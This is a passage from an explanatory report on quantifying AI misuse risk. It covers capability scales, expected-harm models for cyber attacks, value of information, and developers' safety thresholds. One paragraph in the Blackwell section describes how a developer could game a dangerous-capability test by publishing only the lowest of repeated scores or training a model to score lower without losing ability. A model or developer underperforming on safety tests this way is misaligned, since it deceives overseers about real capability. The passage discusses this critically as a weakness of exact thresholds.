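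Researchers have also tried to describe tasks in terms that apply outside any one test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0, where the question makes no such demand, to a top level of 5 or above. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

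The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its average score on the relevant questions was 62%. Adding many more of the hardest ones would lower this to below 40% without changing its ability score. Readers can therefore expect the model to fail most new questions that need level 5 knowledge of natural science, because that level is above its ability.

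The ratings also help check construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They showed that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also demanded several other abilities, and that some tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model, using the model's past marks, to predict whether it would answer a given question correctly. Each program used only the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The table gives each program's AUC for telling the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. The last column is a rough estimate, assuming bell-shaped scores, of how many correct answers a user would flag by mistake to catch 80% of the wrong ones.

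| Questions to predict | AUC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates | Correct answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point | 29% |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points | 34% |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points | 46% |

The predictions get worse as the questions become less familiar, but they remain much better than guessing from an average score, which gives every question the same probability and so has an AUC of 0.5. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones. *Scales++* (2025) also uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions.

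The AUC on unfamiliar benchmarks fell most for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, and these are the models most like today's systems. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and the researchers had too few very hard questions to find its limits. All the questions were text from existing benchmarks, and few required a model to act over many steps. A developer could add scales for avoiding detection or guiding hands-on laboratory work. But the accuracy in the table was measured by comparing predictions with marked answers, and a developer would have few or no real outcomes to compare with predictions about an attack on a defended bank or a novice's attempt to make a weapon.

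## Turning test results into estimates of harm

Even if the invented company knew exactly how well its model could break into defended networks, it still wouldn't know how much damage to expect. That also depends on how many criminals would use the model, how often they would attack, and how much each success would cost the victims. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that developers' safety policies set thresholds for capabilities, which are only a source of risk. They calculate the risk itself as a product:

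expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year, and a model that doubles the success rate adds another $50 million. If there are only two such groups, doubling the success rate adds $1 million. Another model might leave the success rate unchanged but let each of the 100 groups attack five times as often. That would add $200 million a year, and a test of hacking skill could miss the increase in attacks.

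### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, begin by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations for cyber attacks alone, so the modellers drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets. They favour attacks that are already common and those that AI seems likely to help with. This approach could miss entirely new kinds of attack, but they expect these to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

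The second step is to break each scenario into factors. For misuse, the four factors are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The modellers then split the chance of success into the stages of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

Risk modelers have to decide how finely to split an attack into stages. Narrow stages are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with benchmarks. A detailed model also shows which stage defenders should work on. But a list of specific pathways will leave some out, whereas an expert who estimates the overall outcome can allow for them. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same stage, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert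 can estimate each part. They also leave a stage whole when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

Third, they use crime statistics, past cases and expert review to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. To test the review, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of them, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test involved one person and three planted errors, and honest mistakes may be harder to spot.

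The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, because trials with human participants are expensive and quickly go out of date. They want benchmarks that current models can't yet complete, that other researchers trust, and whose tasks resemble the stages of the attack. They also need to be able to rank the tasks by difficulty.

Experts then link the indicators to the factors. An expert might read a description of a coding task and estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if this were the hardest task its AI model could reliably solve. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Once the experts have done this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the modellers can draw a curve relating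 benchmark performance to the factor's value. The experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them. One scenario can take a month of part-time work.

The last step combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. On each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution, which lets the modellers say, for example, that there is a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. This distribution covers the experts' uncertainty about the average year, but not how much worse than average a bad year could be. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses.

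### Nine kinds of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people), although several scenarios depend on it.

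Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated harm. The increase was largest for phishing, where the simulated experts expected AI to write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across scenarios, so a developer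 that tested only whether AI makes attacks more successful would miss part of the effect.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Part of the reduction therefore probably came from the estimation method.

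In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm was higher, in places more than ten times as high. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a model that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told that it could solve all the easier ones too.

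Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help people compare risks and set priorities. Comparing risks within a scenario is reasonable, but comparisons between scenarios depend heavily on the simulated experts, which produced the two odd reductions. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond.

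### How uncertainty compounds

The ranges get wider when factors are multiplied. Suppose the expected harm of $50 million in the first example is the product of five factors: 100 groups, 20 attacks each, a 25% chance of getting into a network, a 20% chance of finishing the attack once inside, and $500,000 of damage. An expert is 95% confident that each figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, so the range for the number of groups is 33 to 300.

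Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the variances add, as they do for the items in a test. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, and factor i is uncertain by a multiple fᵢ, the product is uncertain by a multiple F, where

ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln f₅)²]

Five factors of 3 give ln F = √5 × 1.10 = 2.46, so F is about 12. The expected harm could range from about $4 million to about $580 million.

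The range would be much wider if the errors tended to go in the same direction. An expert who overestimates what AI can do, for example, will probably overestimate several factors at once. The table shows how uncertain the product is when each factor is uncertain by a multiple of 3.

| Number of factors | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.3 | All errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
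| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | 27 |
| 5 | 12 | 38 | 243 |
| 10 | 32 | about 800 | about 59,000 |

If an estimate of harm is uncertain by a factor of 12 either way, a report shouldn't give it as $50.3 million or even $52 million, because the data barely support the first digit. "Tens of millions of dollars, uncertain by about a factor of ten either way" contains nearly all the information. The modellers should keep the extra digits in their working, so that rounding errors don't build up, and drop them when they publish.

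They should also state whether the figure they publish is the median or the mean. The $50 million is the median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is about $110 million, because the high values are much further from the median than the low ones. A threshold for expected harm applies to the mean, which depends on the upper end of the range, where the experts know least. This dependence on the upper end also explains why the simulated experts' narrower ranges reduced the estimated harm from espionage.

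The same calculation shows when a finer breakdown helps. If an expert knows a factor to within a multiple of 3, splitting it into two independent parts improves the estimate only if she knows each part to within a multiple of about 2.2. If each part is as uncertain as the original factor, splitting makes the estimate less precise. With four parts, she has to know each to within a multiple of about 1.7.

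Breaking the estimate into factors can still show how much a defence would help, even when the total is too uncertain to be useful. If a new defence halves attackers' chance of getting into a network and the other four factors stay the same, it halves the expected harm, whether that harm was $4 million or $580 million. This holds only if attackers don't respond by making more attempts or moving to easier targets, which the modellers would have to check separately.

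A breakdown also shows what to study next. Suppose the number of groups is uncertain by a factor of 10 and each of the other four quantities by a factor of 3. The total is then uncertain by a factor of about 24. Learning one of the other four exactly would reduce this to about 20, while narrowing the uncertainty in the number of groups to a factor of 3 would reduce it to about 12.

### Expected harm as a common threshold

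Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this kind of model to compare developers' policies. Google's threshold for cyber attacks refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's describes what a model can do. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when they wrote. They propose expected harm as the common measure for misuse, and calculate the extra harm from AI by adding up the difference for each type of attack:

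extra harm = sum of (attempts × success rate × damage with AI) − (attempts × success rate × damage without AI)

They then multiply by a number for how easily criminals could use the model, set at 1 for access through a public interface.

One analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this cost among ten types of attack and estimates how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, a 60% success rate for the additional attempts, and $4 million of damage per success, which comes to $12 billion of additional damage a year.

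| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year if cybercrime costs $500 billion | If it costs $100 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download and modify | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $78.7 billion |
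| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

These figures are much too precise. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack so they added up to $500 billion, and had no measurements of the effect of vetting customers. They did not run the simulation that Murray and colleagues recommend, so the table reflects only the uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues present the figures as illustrations and warn against using them in release decisions without independent validation.

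The 60% success rate is still very uncertain. It comes from a simulated corporate network, where Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a ransomware attack, and got 8.4%. They did not resolve the difference. Using 8.4% would cut the total for public access from about $68 billion to about $52 billion. The effect is modest because almost three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks that need less skill, a split the researchers chose themselves.

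Anterola and colleagues compare their estimates of harm with $1 billion, one of the levels of damage that California's law on advanced AI treats as catastrophic. Their conclusion that harm from public access would exceed this level is more reliable than the exact figures, because their central estimate would have to be 68 times too high to fall below it. Even if defenders used AI to cancel out all the extra harm from the less skilled attacks, about $18 billion would remain. The comparison is still loose, because the law refers to a single incident and the estimate adds up many small ones over a year. The estimate for vetted customers is much less secure, because it is only about a third of $1 billion and depends on guesses about how well vetting works.

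The paper's proposed cyber threshold is based on test results rather than these dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole attack on the simulated network at least some of the time, within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. No model before 2026 had done this. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6, so both would have crossed the threshold. Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended networks, but the paper doesn't give the scores that would trigger them.

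Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt isn't enough to cross the threshold. But they use Clopper–Pearson intervals, for which a single success always meets this condition, so it adds no protection. The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would cross the threshold 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 100. A rule that required the lower end to be above 5% would need at least three successes in ten attempts, though someone would have to justify the 5%.

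For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed, or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate these quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks. They also found no biological test that covers every stage of an attack, is still hard for current models, and has been checked by independent groups.

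The existing results look more exact than they are. In Anthropic's trials, experts' written plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals for these small trials. The novice laboratory trial's results were consistent with both no effect and a doubling, so a gap as small as the one between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance.

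The paper describes a possible biological threshold for use once experts have estimated how AI affects the hardest stages of an attack. The threshold would be crossed if AI doubled the chance of success in at least 10% of simulations. A wide range of estimates would therefore trigger safeguards sooner than a narrow range with the same middle value. This treats uncertainty cautiously and gives developers a reason to pay for better evidence.

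For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of five times the normal rate of progress, sustained for three months. They did not use expected harm because they saw no single route from faster research to harm. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the normal rate.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risks from AI, such as human extinction, are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster could justify a probability with the frequency of similar past events, or with a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. A good record on elections or wars doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk of something unprecedented.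 By the rule of three, it would take about 300 comparable cases without a disaster to rule out a 1% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

Forecasters reply that people who reject numbers still make predictions, but in words such as "negligible" that readers understand differently. Numbers also let observers follow how opinions change. In December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news articles contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasters add that people who are repeatedly wrong about short-term progress in AI deserve less trust when they predict its long-term effects.

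The reply is right that "one in a thousand" is easier to understand and to dispute than "very unlikely". But a clear estimate can still be wrong. The Ukraine example is a single question that events settled within months, so it isn't evidence that the same people can estimate the chance of extinction this century. A follow-up to one forecasting tournament found that much of the disagreement about existential risk from AI came from basic differences in worldview, and averaging the forecasts doesn't show which worldview is correct.

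SaferAI's researchers compare their work with probabilistic risk assessment in the nuclear industry, where engineers estimate the chance of a serious accident by multiplying the chances that pumps, valves and operators fail. The first large American study, published in 1975, put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary. Yet the panel considered the method valuable, and the study's breakdown of risks by cause proved useful even though its total was in doubt. It had found that small leaks and operator errors were a larger danger than the big pipe break regulators had focused on. In March 1979, a stuck valve and mistakes by operators caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

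The comparison supports building such risk models for AI, but it gives little reason to trust their totals yet. Nuclear engineers have records of how often each type of pump fails, and pumps don't adapt to new safeguards as criminals do. AI models also improve so quickly that a benchmark may stop being useful before anyone has checked the predictions that depend on it. By July 2026, AI models were solving about 93% of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks used in the cyber risk models published seven months earlier.

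The objection that there are no past cases applies fully to extinction and almost fully to large biological attacks. It is much weaker for ransomware and phishing, which happen constantly, although records are incomplete because victims often hide attacks and criminals rarely publish their failures. The objection about personal judgement applies to every misuse model when experts turn benchmark scores into effects on crime, because nobody has data on that link. The dollar totals for cyber attacks therefore currently deserve much of the scepticism that Narayanan and Kapoor direct at extinction forecasts. Their advice to choose policies that work across a range of estimates is also sound for misuse. The proposed cyber threshold follows this advice because it does not rely on the dollar figures.

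The main difference between misuse models and extinction forecasts is that people can find and correct errors in misuse models. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before trials of AI-assisted hacking and comparing them with the results. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. If the companies see no increase, the modellers will have good reason to revise that estimate. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI models, defences and criminal tactics will all have changed in the meantime.

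## When a finer finding changes a decision

An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten can still settle a decision if every value in its range leads to the same choice. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing without it.

Suppose the vice-president at the invented company expects a benefit of 10 from releasing a model. If the model is dangerous, the release also does 100 of harm. Delay brings 0. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, then

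expected result of release = 10 − 100p

which is above zero as long as p is below 10%. If her team refines its estimate from 2% to 2.3%, the expected result drops from 8 to 7.7 and she releases anyway. Refining 9% to 11% reverses the choice, because the expected result goes from 1 to −1. The size of the correction matters less than where it falls. Going from 2% to 9% more than quadruples the risk, and she would still release.

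A perfect test would tell her for certain whether the model is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 8%, she would release without the test, with an expected value of 2. With the test, she would release only in the 92% of cases where the model is safe, which raises the expected value to 9.2, so the test is worth 7.2. If the chance of danger is 1%, the test is worth only 0.9.

| Chance of danger | Best choice without the test | Expected result without it | Expected result with it | Value of the test |
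|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | release | 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 8% | release | 2 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| 10% | either | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 20% | delay | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 60% | delay | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The test is worth most when her estimate is at the cut-off. But a finding that barely reverses her choice is worth little, since correcting her estimate from 9% to 11% reduces her expected loss by only 1. Tests are valuable when they can move her estimate far past the cut-off.

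Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose one raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If she initially puts the chance of danger at 8%, an alarm raises it to 28% and a pass lowers it to about 1%, so she delays after an alarm and releases after a pass. The test is worth 4.6. If she initially puts the chance at 1%, an alarm raises it only to about 4%, and the test is worth nothing because she would release whatever the result.

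The useful level of detail also depends on her options. Suppose she can release the model with safeguards that cut the benefit to 8 and the harm to 20. She should release it without safeguards below 2.5%, use the safeguards between 2.5% and 40%, and delay above that. She now needs to distinguish 2% from 3%, but no longer 9% from 11%.

### Blackwell's result and where it fails

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a more informative signal never harms an ideal decision-maker who gets it free. Blackwell called signal A more informative than signal B if someone who has only A can reproduce B by discarding part of A or adding random noise to it. The decision-maker can do at least as well with A as with B because she can ignore the extra information. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if A is at least as good as B for every possible decision, B is a degraded version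 of A.

For example, the company could divide its alarms into strong ones, which 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe models set off, and weak ones, which 10% of dangerous models and 15% of safe models set off. If the chance of danger was 8% before the test, a weak alarm lowers it to about 5%, so if safeguards aren't an option, the vice-president can release the model after all. The value of the test rises from 4.6 to 5.3.

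Blackwell's definition of "more informative" is stricter than "more detailed". A table of scores in 20 equal categories is more informative than their average, because a reader can calculate the average from the table. A score with three decimal places from 50 items isn't more informative than a rounded score from 1,000. Many pairs of tests can't be ranked, such as one that better detects hacking skill and another that better detects knowledge of weapons.

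The theorem also assumes that getting and using information takes no time or other resources. If the company loses 1 unit of benefit for each month of testing, a perfect test is worth a wait of up to seven months at 8%, but not even one month at 1%. Reading takes time too. A manager with an hour to read a 300-page card may miss the page that would have changed her mind, and every page that can't change her mind makes this more likely.

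Blackwell's ideal reader also knows how noisy each result is, which real readers often misjudge. Suppose the vice-president starts out thinking there is a 1% chance the model is dangerous, and delays release if any of 20 categories raises an alarm. By chance alone, 64% of safe models would raise at least one. Even if the alarms caught every dangerous model, delaying so many safe ones would lower her expected result from 9 to about 3.5, so she would do better with only the overall score.

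Finally, the theorem assumes that the test stays as reliable once people start to use it. A developer that wants a particular result can optimise for the published measure. Suppose a model's true success rate is 53% and the company must restrict any model that reaches 50%. On 200 fresh tasks, the model would score below 50% about 18% of the time. If the company ran the test five times and published only the lowest score, that score would be below 50% in 63% of cases. The company could also train the model on similar tasks to lower its test score without reducing its underlying ability. Exact thresholds make both tactics easier, but they also make it easier for outsiders to see whether a developer has kept its word.

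### How developers turn scores into levels

A decision-maker with three options needs no more than three levels in a finding, provided that the boundaries between levels match the points at which she would change her choice. Developers' safety policies follow this logic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original policy as a set of if-then commitments, which require stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability.

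OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A High model requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

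Earlier versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI removed them because they had played no part in how it carried out the policy. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the two remaining levels correspond to specific commitments. Although the difference between low and medium didn't affect OpenAI's own decisions, other readers may have used it to follow progress.

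To assign a level, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached the level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results along with any other evidence. The committee can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as attacks by human experts. The company's leaders make the final decision.

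A finer score can show that models are nearing a risk threshold while there is still time to build safeguards, even when the risk level has not changed. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it did not release a model that it treated as High until February 2026.

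Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are also broad. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and use them. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. A precise ranking of the two models' biological skills would have changed those protections only if it had put one of them outside CB-1.

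CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, not a change of substance, but a model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing a leading specialist might have met the earlier description and would not meet the new one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, written after the change, concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but was not CB-2. A more precise measurement of the uplift would not have settled whether it qualified as CB-2.

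Other companies make different choices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies. Microsoft had four levels and defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible, while xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. Flexibility has a drawback, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its promises. It scored the same twelve companies' written policies, but not their conduct, against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%.

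Anthropic has since moved further from strict thresholds. Version 3 of its policy puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, from the same online summary as the CB-1 definition. This can prevent a small difference in scores from deciding whether a model is released, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict which finding would stop a release.

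### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it "cannot rule out" that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI based this judgment on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

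By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it built a complete attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

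The stronger evidence affected OpenAI's immediate choices less than the weaker evidence had, because the company had already tightened its controls on 7 August. But it helped with decisions about release. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available with safeguards, and to give a small group of testers the most advanced cyber capabilities first.

The phrase "cannot rule out" does not commit OpenAI to anything very definite, because it is not one of the Safety Advisory Group's three possible findings. The framework requires additional safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. If a model has reached Critical, it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it did not define that standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios'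 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for checking whether pausing only some of the work was enough.

Read literally, the phrase requires almost no evidence, because 300 failures in a row are still consistent with a 1% success rate, by the rule of three. A developer can justify a precaution after a few days of testing but may need months to show that it is unnecessary.

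"Cannot rule out" is informative only if the developer says how much doubt it would accept. In the release example, the accepted doubt is the benefit divided by the harm (10/100), or 10%. If the harm were 1,000, it would be 1%. OpenAI's framework covers harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so even a small chance of them could justify costly precautions. But if a developer said "cannot rule out" about every model, readers couldn't tell which models worried it most.

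Developers also resolve doubt in different directions. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. In 2026, it had more doubt than before about whether Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but still judged that it was. These decisions are consistent if Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was much less likely to have reached CB-2 than Opus 4 was to need ASL-3. To check this, readers would need to know roughly how likely Anthropic thought each possibility was and what probability would have changed each decision. Even a range such as "5% to 20%" would help more than another decimal place in a test score.

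### Patients on either side of a round number

Doctors also turn continuous measurements into a few levels, and hospital records show some of the drawbacks. Researchers analysed three decades of intensive care data, including levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In recent data, the risk of death was highest at moderate levels, about 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre, and lower for patients with much more, although more creatinine should mean more danger. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis, which does the work of the kidneys, jumped at 3 milligrams per decilitre and again at 6.

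Sodium showed a similar pattern. The risk of death rose as sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145 units, then fell beyond 150, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. This is probably because patients above a cut-off got treatment that would also have helped some of those just below it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because treatment wasn't randomized and few patients had extreme values. Some jumps at round numbers in older data became smaller over time, which is consistent with doctors moving from single cut-offs to weighing several factors.

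AI developers can create the same problem. If one model passes 98 of the invented company's 200 hacking tasks and another passes 102, chance could easily explain the difference. Yet under the 50% rule, the company would release the first to the public and the second only to vetted customers. The company could make the change in safeguards less abrupt by adding stronger monitoring for models that score between 40% and 50%. It could also retest models that score close to 50% on new tasks, as long as it counted all the results.

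The hospital data also show how records of harm can mislead. In an older dataset of pneumonia patients, those with asthma had 20% lower odds of dying than the others, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. Similarly, Critical models might cause less recorded damage than High ones because developers guard them better. Someone who didn't account for those safeguards could conclude that the more capable models were safer and remove the safeguards that had kept the damage low.

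Broad levels also give too little information to readers whose cut-offs differ from the developer's. A rating of "below 10%" is enough for the vice-president to choose between release and delay, but not for a bank that would gain 10 from using the model and lose 500 if it were dangerous, because the bank's cut-off is 2%. The company could keep its broad levels for its own decisions and publish the estimated range for other readers.

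### Whether companies act on outside findings

Even a finding that should change a decision has no effect if nobody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside tests. It covers 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings and classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own policies.

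Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the outside finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

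The 86% of findings with no documented response would include any problem that a company fixed quietly, or fixed and announced without crediting the tester. The true response rate could therefore be much higher than 14%. But outsiders can't verify a private fix, so the study is good evidence that the public record rarely shows whether an evaluation made any difference.

These figures don't separate specific findings from vague ones, so they can't show whether companies responded more often to specific findings. To find out, researchers would have to rate each finding's specificity without knowing how the company responded, then compare findings of similar severity. Otherwise, if testers investigate the worst dangers in most detail, researchers could mistake the effect of severity for the effect of detail. The answer would also be imprecise, because there are only 25 documented responses.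 If half the findings were specific, and companies responded to 20% of those and 8% of the rest, the difference would only just be statistically significant.

The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. The figures don't test that proposal either. But if companies had to say which findings they accepted, what they changed and why they rejected the rest, researchers would at least have the evidence to measure whether detailed findings are more likely than vague ones to change decisions.

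## How readers respond to precise and vague estimates

Two people can understand the same sentence very differently. In 1961, President Kennedy asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that it had "a fair chance of success". According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the general who wrote the report expected people to read this as "not too good", while Kennedy reportedly thought it meant something better. The invasion failed, and the general came to believe that his wording had contributed to the mistake.

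### What people understand by "likely"

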